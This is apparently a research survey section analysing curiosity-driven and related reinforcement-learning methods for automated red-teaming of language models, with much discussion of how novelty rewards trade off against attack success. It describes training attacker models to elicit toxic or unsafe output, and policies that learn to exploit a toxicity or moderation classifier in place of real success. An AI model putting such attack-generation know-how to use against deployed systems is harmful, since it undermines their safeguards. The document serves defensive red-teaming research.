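In *text continuation*, the policy received the first four words of a film review and added at most ten tokens. The target, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews, then continued the text. In *instruction following*, the policy received three ordinary instructions and wrote a fourth of at most 20 tokens, which the target received as a user's request. The targets were GPT2-alpaca, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Dolly-v2-7B, a Databricks model with about 7 billion parameters.

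Hong and colleagues compared curiosity-driven red-teaming with four other methods:

- success-only training, with the KL penalty
- response-diversity training, which also rewards variety in the target's responses (their version of the reward that Casper and colleagues had applied to prompts)
- zero-shot prompting, which does not train the red-team model but asks it to provoke a toxic conversation
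- few-shot prompting, which adds examples of test cases that have already worked.

Each method ran with three random seeds and generated 100,000 test cases per run in text continuation and 40,000 in instruction following. All the methods trained for the same number of rounds, set by whichever method first kept its average reward above 0.9 for ten rounds in a row.

They measured success by *quality*, the share of test cases whose responses the classifier rates at or above a threshold $\tau$. Since the threshold is arbitrary, they plotted results for many values between 0 and 1. A method that provokes many mildly toxic responses does well at low thresholds and badly at high ones. At each threshold, they also measured the diversity of the test cases that passed it, using Self-BLEU and embedding similarity on the random subsets of 100.

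Both measures cover everything the policy wrote throughout training. They suit a developer who wants to keep all the successful test cases, but are less informative for one who wants to generate new attacks with the trained policy. The full collection could be varied even if the policy was writing a much narrower range of test cases by the end.

In text continuation, the test case includes the opening of the review. If the diversity scores cover the whole test case, as the paper's description implies, some of the measured variety comes from the dataset rather than the policy. This should raise the scores of all the methods.

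### Results

In text continuation, curiosity-driven red-teaming produced about as many successful test cases as the other reinforcement-learning methods at every threshold, and its test cases were much more diverse by both measures. Hong and colleagues conclude that the extra terms did not reduce success in this task.

In instruction following, the method had higher success than all four alternatives against both targets, and greater diversity overall. The researchers had not expected the higher success. They suggest that prompts which provoke toxic responses are harder to find in this task, so a policy that explores more finds more of them. This is plausible, since training a policy only for success has nothing to reinforce if the policy never finds a good test case.

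For GPT2-alpaca, success-only training also had high diversity, but few of its test cases passed thresholds above 0.2. High diversity means little in this case, because a policy that has found no high-reward outputs to repeat may remain as varied as it was before training.

Response-diversity training was nearly as successful as curiosity-driven red-teaming, but its test cases were less diverse. Against Dolly, the target's responses were also less diverse, even though the training rewarded response diversity. Hong and colleagues suspect this is because the method compares responses only within the current batch.

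They then tested two stronger targets, Vicuna-7B and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, using 120,000 test cases per method because successes were harder to find. They also counted the unique test cases whose responses scored above 0.9. Curiosity-driven red-teaming found about 50,000 against each target, or roughly 42 per cent of its test cases. They reported around 500 for the baselines. Against Vicuna, response-diversity training provoked a larger share of toxic responses than curiosity-driven red-teaming, but most of its test cases were exact duplicates.

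Success-only training was also erratic. Four runs against gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 unique successes. Two runs produced repetitive prompts that often succeeded, and the other two produced varied prompts that hardly ever did. The average is about 2,100, so "around 500" understates this baseline. Still, even the best run found only a sixth as many unique successes as curiosity-driven red-teaming.

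The count of unique test cases is useful because it does not depend on Self-BLEU or the encoder, both of which the method trains against. But it is very lenient, since two test cases that differ by a single space count as different. A high count rules out large-scale exact copying, but the test cases could still be one idea worded 50,000 ways.

The method also worked outside these tasks. It elicited some toxic responses from Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had trained to avoid them. In a test with the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, it was as successful as training for success alone, with much higher diversity.

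### How reliable the success scores are

All these success rates depend on a toxicity classifier, and a policy can learn to exploit a classifier's mistakes. Hong and colleagues checked for this using responses from the Dolly experiment. The classifier's ratings had correlations of 0.95 and 0.92 with those of two other toxicity classifiers. They also had GPT-4 label 3,000 responses from each method as toxic or not.

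The comparison with GPT-4 is less reassuring than they suggest. They report a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.94, but the published table of agreement gives different values for toxic responses:

| | Classifier: not toxic | Classifier: toxic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: not toxic | 52.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4: toxic | 3.6% | 23.6% |

The classifier labelled 44.5 per cent of the responses toxic. Both it and GPT-4 labelled 23.6 per cent of all responses toxic, so the classifier's precision for toxic responses is 23.6/44.5, or 0.53. By GPT-4's labels, nearly half of the apparent successes were not toxic, even though its instructions defined toxicity broadly, to include anything that could make somebody uncomfortable. The reported figures match the table only if "not toxic" is the class of interest and precision and recall are swapped.

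This affects the absolute success rates more than the ranking of the methods. The table combines responses from all the methods, so it does not show whether curiosity-driven red-teaming benefited more than the others from the classifier's errors. Curiosity-driven red-teaming had more opportunity to benefit, because a policy that searches more widely also finds more of the classifier's mistakes.

Garbled test cases may also inflate scores. Hong and colleagues counted every test case that passed the threshold, however unnatural its wording. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier evaluations for this. Their benchmark, *RedRFT*, reimplements five red-teaming methods and excludes test cases that a gibberish classifier rejects.

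### What each term contributed

To find out which terms mattered, Hong and colleagues repeated the text-continuation experiment with different combinations.

The entropy bonus alone slightly raised success and embedding diversity but left Self-BLEU diversity unchanged. The Self-BLEU reward raised both Self-BLEU and embedding diversity, although it measures only the first. Combining the entropy bonus with the novelty rewards raised diversity further. The version with all three terms had the highest diversity and about the same success as the others.

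The penalty on repeated wording also increased variety of meaning, which is surprising because a paraphrase counts as fully different under Self-BLEU. The test cases were short, which probably helped. There are only so many ways to express one idea in ten tokens, so a policy that has to keep changing its words must eventually change the subject. With longer test cases, it could reword the same idea many more times. Embeddings also depend partly on wording, so part of the gain in embedding diversity may not be a gain in variety of meaning.

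Simpler changes to success-only training did not achieve the same result. Besides the KL weights already described, Hong and colleagues tried raising the temperature from 0.7 to 2.0. This made the test cases more varied, but still far less so than those from curiosity-driven red-teaming at 0.7.

The KL penalty may not matter much at the published weight. When Zheng and colleagues removed it from their version of the method, the combined score for toxicity and diversity stayed about the same. The score fell sharply only when they also stopped using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Both the penalty and LoRA keep the policy close to the original model, and LoRA alone was apparently enough.

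Hong and colleagues also varied the weight of each new term. Both novelty rewards worked best at a weight of 1.0. For the entropy bonus, success and diversity were similar at every weight they tried below 1.0, but success fell considerably at 1.0 because the bonus became much larger than the success score, which can never exceed 1. A ten-token test case that earns a bonus of 0.3 at the published weight would earn 30 at a weight of 1.0, so the policy gains far more from being unpredictable than from succeeding.

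### The case for memory

Hong and colleagues conclude from these comparisons that methods with a memory of past test cases increase coverage more than methods without one. The entropy bonus and a higher temperature each did little on their own, and response-diversity training, which uses only the current batch, also fell short.

The reasoning behind this conclusion is sound, but the experimental support is weaker. The experiments tested the combinations on one small target, with the entropy bonus at a weight of 0.01 and the novelty rewards at 1.0, so the bonus was the weaker intervention. The weight study partly addresses this objection, since larger entropy weights brought no clear benefit before they began to do harm. The improvement was also in diversity under the two measures that the novelty rewards optimise, which is not the same as coverage.

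The entropy bonus lowered Self-BLEU in the later experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues, but not in the 2024 study. In both, randomness alone did not make the policy search for new kinds of attack.

Memory also has a drawback, because the novelty rewards can come to dominate the objective. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their weights need tuning and that the best values may depend on the model and the task. They used the same weights in all their experiments, which suggests some robustness, but they also used the same red-team model every time. They suggest adjusting the weights automatically during training, or using an algorithm that puts the main reward first and pursues novelty only after that.

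### Use since 2024

Newer work still uses the original method, both as a component and as a baseline. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) combines Self-BLEU and embedding similarity in a diversity reward, but only for its warm-up stage, in which the red-team model explores different strategies. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) uses both novelty rewards with a history that contains only successful attacks. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) includes the original method as one of its baselines, with 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models as both red-team model and target. In November 2026, Tava listed the original method among the main ones that reward diversity directly.

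The "curiosity" baseline in later papers is not always the original 2024 method. Zheng and colleagues found that Self-BLEU became too slow as the history grew, so they compare each test case with a random sample of at most 768 past test cases (three batches' worth). They also set the entropy weight to 0.001, a tenth of the original. Beutel and colleagues kept all the published weights but shortened the history to ten batches and added a length penalty. Both versions reduce the memory of past test cases, to which Hong and colleagues attribute the method's success, so a poor result for either is weaker evidence against the original.

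## How novelty rewards trade off against attack success

In the experiments of Hong and colleagues, curiosity-driven red-teaming succeeded at least as often as success-only training, so its novelty rewards seemed to cost nothing. Later studies have often found a cost, and in one of them the success rate fell by more than half. Statements about this cost can mean different things:

- Novelty rewards lower the *average success rate*, the share of test cases that work.
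- Novelty rewards lower the number of *distinct successes*, so the developer learns about fewer faults.
- No policy can be best at both success and diversity.

### Average success and distinct successes

If a policy writes $N$ test cases, a share $s$ of them succeed, and a share $u$ of the successes are distinct, then the number of distinct successes is

$$D = N \cdot s \cdot u.$$

A novelty reward that halves $s$ still raises $D$ if it more than doubles $u$. Suppose a policy trained only for success generates 1,000 test cases and 900 of them work, but all 900 are variations on 5 ideas. A second policy also generates 1,000 test cases, and only 400 work, but they cover 80 ideas. The second policy's average success is less than half as high, but the developer learns of 16 times as many ideas that work.

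*Stable-GFlowNet* measures attack success and diversity separately. The researchers drew 1,024 test cases from each trained red-team model and grouped the successful ones by meaning. The table gives averages over three trials, with the number of successes calculated from the success rate.

| | Success rate | Successes | Distinct groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without novelty rewards | 91.7% | 939 | 3 |
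| PPO with curiosity rewards | 36.8% | 376 | 4 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 | 75 |
| The study's own method | 92.6% | 948 | 134 |

Adding the curiosity rewards cut the success rate by 55 percentage points. It didn't lower the number of distinct groups, but it hardly raised it either, since the figure of 4 has a standard deviation of 3. Jailbreak-R1 succeeded least often of the four but found 25 times as many groups as plain PPO. The comparison is uneven because Jailbreak-R1 is a larger model that the researchers did not retrain for this target, but it shows that a method can have a low success rate and still find many distinct successes.

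A low success rate limits how many distinct successful attacks a policy can find. At a rate of 0.5 per cent, 1,000 test cases yield about five successes, and so at most about five distinct ones, however varied the test cases are.

### When a failure earns more than a success

Novelty rewards can reduce attack success because the objective adds success and novelty together, so enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. For example, a novel test case that fails can score as high as one that works well but resembles many earlier test cases.

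| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Success score | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Mean cosine similarity | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Total with novelty weights of 1 | −0.45 | −0.10 |
| Total with novelty weights of 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

At the published weights of 1, B gets the higher reward. (It makes no difference that both totals are negative, because the policy gradient depends on how each reward compares with the expected one.) If both novelty terms have the weight $w$, A wins when

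$$0.95 - 1.4w > 0.10 - 0.2w,$$

which means when $w$ is below about 0.71. As the policy repeats A, the Self-BLEU score of A rises towards 1, and the break-even weight falls to about 0.61.

The success scores of two prompts can differ by at most 1, but their combined Self-BLEU and embedding similarity scores can differ by 2 or more. If each similarity term has a weight of 1, a prompt that succeeds fully can therefore receive a lower total reward than a more novel prompt that fails completely.

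The policy won't keep generating B, because repeating B makes it familiar too. But it can switch to another novel failure, and there are usually far more of those than novel successes. At weights of 1, a test case C with a success score of 0.7, a Self-BLEU score of 0.4 and a mean similarity of 0.3 would have a total of 0.00, which is higher than the total for either A or B. How much the novelty rewards reduce average success therefore depends largely on how easily the policy can find test cases like C.

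There is some evidence that novel test cases are less likely to succeed. In Tava's experiments, test cases close to an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the others. A similarity penalty pushes the policy away from those test cases. It also pushes the policy away from past failures, so it should reduce attack success most when the history is mostly successes, as it is late in training, or entirely successes, as in TriPlay-RL. However, Tava's runs had no novelty reward, so they don't directly measure how much one reduces attack success.

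### How much success buys how much diversity

Zhao and colleagues measured the trade-off for curiosity-driven red-teaming by lowering the weight on the success score and keeping the other weights fixed. The target was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and a response counted as unsafe if the classifier gave it a probability above 0.5. The table gives averages over three runs. The diversity scores cover only successful test cases, and higher values mean more diversity.

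| | Success rate | One minus Self-BLEU | Vendi score, n-grams | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success-only training | 0.885 | 0.037 | 0.004 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity, success weight 1.0 | 0.868 | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| Curiosity, success weight 0.4 | 0.692 | 0.802 | 0.559 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| Curiosity, success weight 0.3 | 0.444 | 0.829 | 0.767 | 0.355 | 0.083 |

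At a success weight of 1.0, success with the extra terms was 1.7 percentage points lower than with success-only training, a difference close to the uncertainty in either figure. Diversity was much higher on every measure.

After that, further gains in diversity came with large losses in attack success. Lowering the weight to 0.4 reduced success by another 17.6 points and raised Self-BLEU diversity by 0.23. Lowering it further to 0.3 reduced success by 24.8 points and raised diversity by only 0.03, which is less than a tenth as much diversity per point of success lost.

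The later gains were also only in wording. The two embedding measures barely changed between weights of 1.0 and 0.3, although the success rate fell by half. This fits the way the averaged embedding reward hardly responds to new test cases once the history is long, while the Self-BLEU reward still does. If "distinct" means different in meaning, the policy at 0.3 probably found fewer distinct successes than the one at 1.0, since it had about half as many successes and they were no more varied.

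The novelty rewards may not cause all of this. Lowering the success weight to 0.3 changes the relative weights in the policy's objective in the same way as multiplying every other weight by 3.3, including those on the entropy bonus, the gibberish penalty and the KL penalty.

The table probably overstates how much real success the other settings gave up, because part of success-only training's lead came from quirks of the classifier it trained against. Zhao and colleagues rescored the test cases with a second hate-speech classifier, which the policies had not encountered in training. Success-only training had a much lower success rate under this classifier. The drop was smaller for methods with moderate success rates, and the group with the lowest rates had more successes under the second classifier than under the first.

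### The same weights against a harder target

The favourable result at a weight of 1.0 did not carry over to better-defended models. When Zhao and colleagues targeted Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, the success rate of curiosity-driven red-teaming dropped sharply. Success-only training still succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, judging by the threshold Zhao and colleagues chose for their own method to match that rate. Hong and colleagues had also achieved limited success against the Llama-2 model, finding 196 prompts that worked.

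The example of A, B and C suggests why. A well-defended target makes C rarer, while novel failures like B remain just as easy to find. A policy that has found one reliable attack earns up to 1 for it at first, but the novelty rewards soon push it toward other attacks, most of which fail.

This makes a fixed weight hard to choose in advance. The right weight also depends on which novelty reward is used. For example, the nearest-neighbour version lowered attack success at the same weight because its penalty is stronger.

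### Differences between training runs

Beutel and colleagues tested several methods against GPT-4 Turbo, using red-team models about the size of GPT-3.5. Each model made ten successive attempts at each held-out request from a collection of harmful questions, and could see its earlier attempts. An attempt succeeded if OpenAI's moderation classifier scored GPT-4 Turbo's response above 0.5 in any category. The table shows averages over all ten attempts and, for the trained methods, over three training runs. Diversity is the average cosine distance between test cases, and style diversity is the same measure with the topic removed from the embeddings.

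| | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Success-only training | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 |
| Curiosity rewards | 0.69 ± 0.42 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Multi-step method | 0.86 ± 0.09 | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 |
| Multi-step method, style reward | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 |

The curiosity rewards lowered the success rate by an average of 27 percentage points, but the three runs differed so much that this average may not describe any of them. If the ranges are standard deviations, two runs with success rates of 0.93 and one of 0.20 would produce almost exactly the published figures. The 27-point gap is also only slightly larger than its standard error. The table is better evidence that curiosity rewards make success unpredictable than that they lower it by any particular amount.

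Success-only training was the erratic method in Hong and colleagues' experiments but was very consistent in those of Beutel and colleagues. This may be because Beutel and colleagues started from a much more capable red-team model, which would depend less on luck for its first successes.

The curiosity model usually succeeded on its first attempt at a request and did worse on later ones. It was trained on single attempts, but in the test each conversation also contained its earlier attempts. The model trained only for success had the same mismatch, but it writes nearly the same test case every time, so the unfamiliar context does it little harm. Part of the 27-point gap may therefore come from testing repeated attempts in one conversation.

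How much the lower averages matter depends on what the developer needs. When Beutel and colleagues counted only the best of the ten attempts at each request, both success-only training and the multi-step methods reached 100 per cent. But this measure counted any unsafe response as a success, even one unrelated to the request. When a second judge checked whether the response fulfilled the request, success-only training scored 0, the curiosity model 0.01 and the multi-step methods 0.03. The models had mostly learned to trigger the moderation classifier in whatever way worked.

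An NVIDIA study found an even larger difference between two configurations. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to attack other models to achieve goals stated in ordinary language, such as making the target output control codes for a computer terminal. They wanted it to handle goals it had not seen in training. Without a diversity reward, their best model succeeded 85 per cent of the time on training goals and 29 per cent on unseen goals, compared with 34 and 21 per cent for the untrained model.

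In two configurations, they then added a diversity term with the same weight as the success reward. The term penalised each test case for its average cosine similarity to a set of reference attacks that Qwen3-8B generated before training.

| | First configuration | Second configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Target and judge during training | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12b-it |
| Passes over the training data | 1 | 3 |
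| Success on training goals | slightly lower | extremely low |
| Success on unseen goals | higher | – |
| Diversity of successful attacks | higher | – |

In the first configuration, the successful attacks were more diverse than even the untrained model's, but Padmakumar and colleagues could not identify anything new about them when they read them. The second configuration had been the best one without the diversity term, but training collapsed when the term was added, and they could not explain why. They ran each configuration once and did not have the computing power to try other weights.

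Several features of the set-up could have contributed. The reference set never changes, so the hundredth copy of an unusual attack gets the same diversity reward as the first. Like the averaged reward in curiosity-driven red-teaming, this reward depends only on the mean vector of the set, but here the mean is fixed. The reward therefore favors distance from the untrained model's style.

The scale of the rewards may have been a problem too. According to the paper's appendix, a successful attack earned 0.2 in both configurations, although elsewhere the paper gives 1 for the second. If 0.2 is right, lowering the average similarity from 0.5 to 0.2 would have earned more reward than a successful attack.

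The training algorithm can also make the diversity term stronger than its weight suggests. Padmakumar and colleagues used GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group, with groups of five attacks. If all five attacks fail in the same way, only the diversity term makes their rewards differ. For example, if their similarities to the reference set are 0.30, 0.31, 0.32, 0.33 and 0.34, the least similar attack has an advantage of about 1.4 and the most similar one about −1.4, whether the diversity weight is 1 or 0.01.

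For a goal at which the policy succeeds 5 per cent of the time, 77 per cent of the groups of five attacks would contain only failures, and each of those groups would train the policy to fail in a more unusual way. When all five attacks succeed, the most unusual success is rewarded most, which is what the designer wants. A diversity reward could therefore be helpful for easy goals and destructive for hard ones. This follows from the formula, but Padmakumar and colleagues did not test whether it caused the collapse.

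### Whether success and diversity must conflict

Strictly speaking, there is almost never a policy that maximizes both novelty and attack success. If one test case succeeds even a little more often than every other, any variety slightly lowers the average success rate. The important question is how large that loss is.

Suppose that 20 kinds of test case succeed 90 per cent of the time and all others succeed 10 per cent of the time. A policy that divides its output evenly among the 20 good kinds succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the same as a policy that writes only one of them. If the first policy adds 20 more kinds, still in equal shares, its success rate falls to 50 per cent. More diversity therefore doesn't lower the success rate until the policy has used all the good kinds, after which it lowers it sharply.

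A method can lose success long before greater diversity makes that unavoidable. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, plain PPO found 3 distinct groups of attacks and the paper's own method found 134, with nearly the same success rate against the same target. Reaching a fourth group therefore did not require success to fall to 37 per cent, as it did under the curiosity rewards. Beutel and colleagues' multi-step method also averaged higher than the curiosity model on both success and diversity, though the difference in success is uncertain. Among the models Padmakumar and colleagues trained, the more successful ones also tended to produce more diverse attacks. These results do not show where the trade-off becomes unavoidable, but they suggest that the curiosity method often falls well short of that limit.

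The results in *ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) do not look much like a trade-off, although Lee and Lee call the trade-off persistent. They trained each method on the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and also used it as the target. Google's Perspective API rated the toxicity of the responses from 0 to 1.

| | Toxicity | Self-BLEU | Unique two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven red-teaming | 0.158 | 0.466 | 34% |
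| Gradient-based red-teaming | 0.467 | 0.403 | 65% |
| GFlowNet | 0.568 | 0.433 | 41% |
| CALM | 0.610 | 0.232 | 44% |
| ToxiPrompt | 0.651 | 0.030 | 95% |

Curiosity-driven red-teaming came last on all three measures. Novelty rewards that traded success for diversity should have produced diverse attacks, so it is more likely that the method trained badly in this setting, perhaps because the weights were unsuitable. The automatic rater was probably right about the low toxicity, because three people who rated some of the most harmful responses from each method also ranked curiosity-driven red-teaming last. The comparison has no success-only baseline, so it can't show how the novelty rewards affected attack success.

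ToxiPrompt trains the red-team model in two stages. The first stage rewards only novelty in wording and meaning, plus a small entropy bonus, and a separate model then paraphrases the best test cases. The second stage starts from this varied set and rewards toxicity, while keeping some reward for novelty. A KL penalty, which weakens as training continues, keeps the policy close to the first stage's model.

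Lee and Lee choose between saved versions of the model by the harmonic mean of diversity $D$ and toxicity $T$:

$$\mathrm{HM} = \frac{2DT}{D+T}.$$

The harmonic mean of two values is high only if both are high. A model with values of 0.9 and 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18. ToxiPrompt scored 0.78, compared with 0.68 for CALM, which extends curiosity-driven red-teaming, and 0.24 for curiosity-driven red-teaming itself.

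In five further experiments, Lee and Lee removed or simplified parts of the method, and diversity and toxicity both fell each time. A well-designed method can therefore raise both. The size of ToxiPrompt's lead is less certain, because at test time it generates several candidates and keeps the one that draws the most toxic response, provided it is novel enough. This selection would raise the toxicity score even if the policy had learned nothing.

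### Why some experiments found no cost

Casper and colleagues drew more toxic responses with their diversity term than without it. Hong and colleagues had higher attack success with novelty rewards in their instruction tasks, which they attribute to better exploration.

This explanation makes sense early in training. At the start of the three runs in Tava's first study, only about 4 per cent of the training test cases succeeded, and only the 39 per cent of groups that contained both successes and failures contributed to the update. By the end, 89 per cent of groups contributed. A novelty reward encourages the policy to try something different while it is still failing, whereas a policy rewarded only for success cannot improve until an attempt happens to succeed.

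But the early advantage of novelty rewards may not last. Hong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both attacked versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction collection, with similar red-team models and the same published weights. Success-only training did poorly in Hong and colleagues' study, which generated 40,000 test cases per run. In Zhao and colleagues' study, which generated 512,000, it reached 88.5 per cent, slightly ahead of the curiosity method. The simplest explanation is that success-only training needed longer to find its first good attacks and then caught up, although the studies also differed in other details.

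Longer training for attack success alone can also make a model less successful on goals it wasn't trained on. Padmakumar and colleagues found that success on some unseen goals peaked before success on the training goals did, which suggests that the model was becoming too specialised. Their diversity term may have helped on unseen goals by slowing that specialisation.

A harder target strengthens both effects, because a success-only policy takes longer to find its first success and a curiosity-driven policy has fewer novel successes to find. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the policy has already found an attack that works. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with the Llama models, success-only training did find working attacks, so it needed little help with exploration, and the curiosity method lost successes by moving away from those attacks without gaining enough to offset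 the loss. These experiments are the most direct evidence that target difficulty matters, because the weights stayed the same while the target changed.

Finally, the studies count different test cases. Hong and colleagues count every test case that the policy wrote during training, while *Stable-GFlowNet* and Beutel and colleagues test only the finished model. Novelty rewards encourage a policy to find a successful kind of test case, use it until it becomes familiar and then abandon it. A policy that did this with ten kinds, writing 4,000 test cases of each with an 80 per cent success rate, would produce 32,000 successes of ten kinds during training. The finished policy might write only the tenth kind, or it might have just abandoned that kind and be failing while it searches for an eleventh.

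This could explain much of the gap between the four groups in *Stable-GFlowNet* and the results of Hong and colleagues, who found about 50,000 unique successes among the 120,000 test cases written for each of their two stronger targets. The rest may come from the definition of "unique", since Hong and colleagues count different strings and *Stable-GFlowNet* counts groups of similar meaning.

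## Reward designs meant to reduce the cost

Curiosity-driven red-teaming adds the rewards for success and novelty at fixed weights, so a novel prompt that fails can score higher than a familiar one that succeeds. Several later designs keep a novelty reward but combine it with success differently. Others drop the similarity penalty and get variety from the training algorithm or from changes to the target model.

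### Success as a constraint

If two responses are both clearly unsafe, a developer has little reason to care that one scores 0.96 and the other 0.83. Zhao and colleagues give this as a reason for DiveR-CT's approach, which sets a required level of success and asks the policy to be as novel as possible while meeting it:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[N(x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[R(y)] \ge d.$$

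Here $d$ is the required average success score, and $N(x)$ combines the nearest-neighbour reward, the Self-BLEU reward, the entropy bonus and the KL penalty with fixed weights. A second constraint of the same kind replaces the gibberish penalty.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to introduce a *Lagrange multiplier*, $\lambda$, which acts as an adjustable weight on success:

$$\max_\pi\, \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\big[N(x) + \lambda\,(R(y) - d)\big].$$

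When the average score $\bar R$ of a batch falls short of $d$, the multiplier rises and success counts for more. When the batch exceeds $d$, the multiplier falls and novelty counts for more. Leaving out a small momentum term, the update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\big(\lambda\, e^{\alpha\lambda(d-\bar R)},\ \lambda_{\max}\big),$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$, a cap of 10 and a starting value of 1. Suppose that $d$ is 0.7 and a batch averages 0.5. A multiplier of 1 rises to 1.04, and a multiplier of 5 rises to 6.11. If the batch averages 0.9 instead, the 5 falls to 4.09. Small multipliers recover slowly, since the same shortfall raises a multiplier of 0.1 by only 0.4 per cent.

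The table shows results for three required scores, each averaged over three runs. The figures in brackets are for curiosity-driven red-teaming, with its success weight chosen to give a similar success rate.

| Required score | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.869 (0.868) | 0.686 (0.692) | 0.485 (0.444) |
| One minus Self-BLEU | 0.746 (0.570) | 0.834 (0.802) | 0.843 (0.829) |
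| Vendi score, n-grams | 0.728 (0.526) | 0.964 (0.559) | 0.969 (0.767) |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.378 (0.360) | 0.391 (0.363) | 0.402 (0.355) |
| Vendi score, embeddings | 0.110 (0.076) | 0.123 (0.084) | 0.128 (0.083) |

The success rate is the share of responses that score above 0.5, but the constraint applies to the average score. The two values are close, presumably because the classifier gives most responses a score near 0 or 1.

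DiveR-CT was more diverse than curiosity-driven red-teaming on all four measures at each level of success. At its strictest setting, it had a higher embedding-based Vendi score than the curiosity method had at any setting, including one where the curiosity method succeeded only 44 per cent of the time. In the middle column, however, 65 per cent of DiveR-CT's three-word sequences were unique, compared with 67 per cent for the curiosity method.

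These results reflect two changes, the constraints and the nearest-neighbour reward. The version of DiveR-CT that compares each test case with the whole history helps to separate their effects. It had the same success rate as the curiosity method in the middle column, 0.692. Its n-gram Vendi score was 0.896 against 0.559, and its embedding Vendi score was 0.117 against 0.084, while Self-BLEU diversity was about the same. Switching to the 16 nearest neighbours added much less. Turning the gibberish constraint back into an ordinary penalty also made little difference, so most of the gain probably came from the constraint on success.

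That is a bit puzzling, because at any fixed value of $\lambda$ the objective is just another weighted sum. A response that scores 0.96 still gets a higher reward than one that scores 0.83, since only the average has to meet the requirement. If the constraint helps, it must be because $\lambda$ changes during training. In the run that Zhao and colleagues plot, the multiplier climbed quickly to its cap and stayed there for about the first 200 of 2,000 steps, so the policy learned to succeed before the novelty rewards had much influence. Later the success score oscillated around the requirement. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the dips act as small resets in which the policy abandons its familiar attacks, and the novelty rewards then steer it towards different ones when it has to succeed again. This is plausible, but the ablations don't test it.

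The adjustable weight also helped against the Llama chat models. The curiosity method's success rate dropped sharply on these models at its standard weight, while DiveR-CT with a required score of 0.6 kept a higher success rate and was still more diverse. DiveR-CT also exploited the classifier less, because the policy is rewarded less for pushing scores to the maximum. Under a second classifier, its test cases succeeded more often than the other methods' at all three levels of success.

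DiveR-CT relies on the required score being attainable. If the target is too robust, $\lambda$ stays at its cap and the objective becomes close to that of success-only training. The method adds little computation, mainly to estimate expected success and expected gibberish separately. The oscillation matters more to anyone who wants to keep using the trained policy, because training might end during a dip.

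### Multiplied rewards

Beutel and colleagues multiply the parts of the reward:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{novelty}} \times R_{\text{length}}.$$

The first factor depends on the goal. A language model writes each goal as an instruction paired with a criterion. In one harmless pair, the instruction is to persuade the user to exercise daily, and the criterion is that the response urges daily exercise. The system turns the criterion into a yes-or-no question for a judge model and uses the judge's probability of "yes" as the success score.

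The second factor applies only to the first attempt at a goal and rewards that attempt for resembling the goal's example prompt. Since the examples differ, this discourages the policy from using the same attack for every goal. From the second attempt onwards, the novelty factor applies instead. The red-team model sees its earlier attempts and whether they worked, and the reward compares the new attempt with them in the style subspace. The length factor ranges from 0.5 to 1.

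With multiplication, a complete failure earns nothing however novel it is. Weak successes are a different matter. Suppose a design multiplied the success score by two novelty factors, one for wording and one for meaning:

| | Success | Novelty of wording | Novelty of meaning | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but familiar | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.076 |
| Weak but novel | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.081 |

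The weak attack earns the higher reward when success is multiplied by novelty, because it is about 10 times as novel as the strong attack and the strong attack is only 9.5 times as successful.

This should happen less often in Beutel and colleagues' method because it uses only one novelty factor per attempt. They also rescale novelty relative to the batch. If the rescaling uses the standard logistic function, an attempt whose novelty is one standard deviation above average gets a factor of 0.73, and an attempt one standard deviation below gets 0.27. A familiar attack with a success score of 0.95 would then earn a lower reward than a novel one only if the novel one scored at least 0.35.

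Multiplying the reward terms weakens exploration. If ten different attempts all have a success score of zero, they all get zero reward, and nothing encourages the policy to try something else. An additive novelty reward would still favour the most unusual failure, which helps before the policy has found any attack that works. Beutel and colleagues note that factors close to zero hurt training, which is why the length factor goes no lower than 0.5. The design therefore suits a capable red-team model that sometimes succeeds from the start, or a judge that gives partial credit.

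If one factor in the product is itself a sum, the policy can also go back to raising one term and neglecting the other. When the aim was unsafe content, the success factor was the average of the judge's rating and a moderation classifier's score. A response that triggered the classifier but had nothing to do with the goal could earn 0.5, and the policy mostly learned to elicit such responses. Multiplying these two scores as well would have prevented this, but it would also have made the first successes harder to find.

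In the unsafe-content experiment, a version trained on single attempts, without the novelty factor, did better than the curiosity baseline. Its success rate was 0.89 compared with 0.69, its diversity 0.11 compared with 0.08, and its style diversity 0.31 compared with 0.21. Much of the improvement therefore came from the goals and example prompts. When Beutel and colleagues varied the parts of the reward, resemblance to the example contributed more to diversity than the judge did. Training on repeated attempts raised diversity further.

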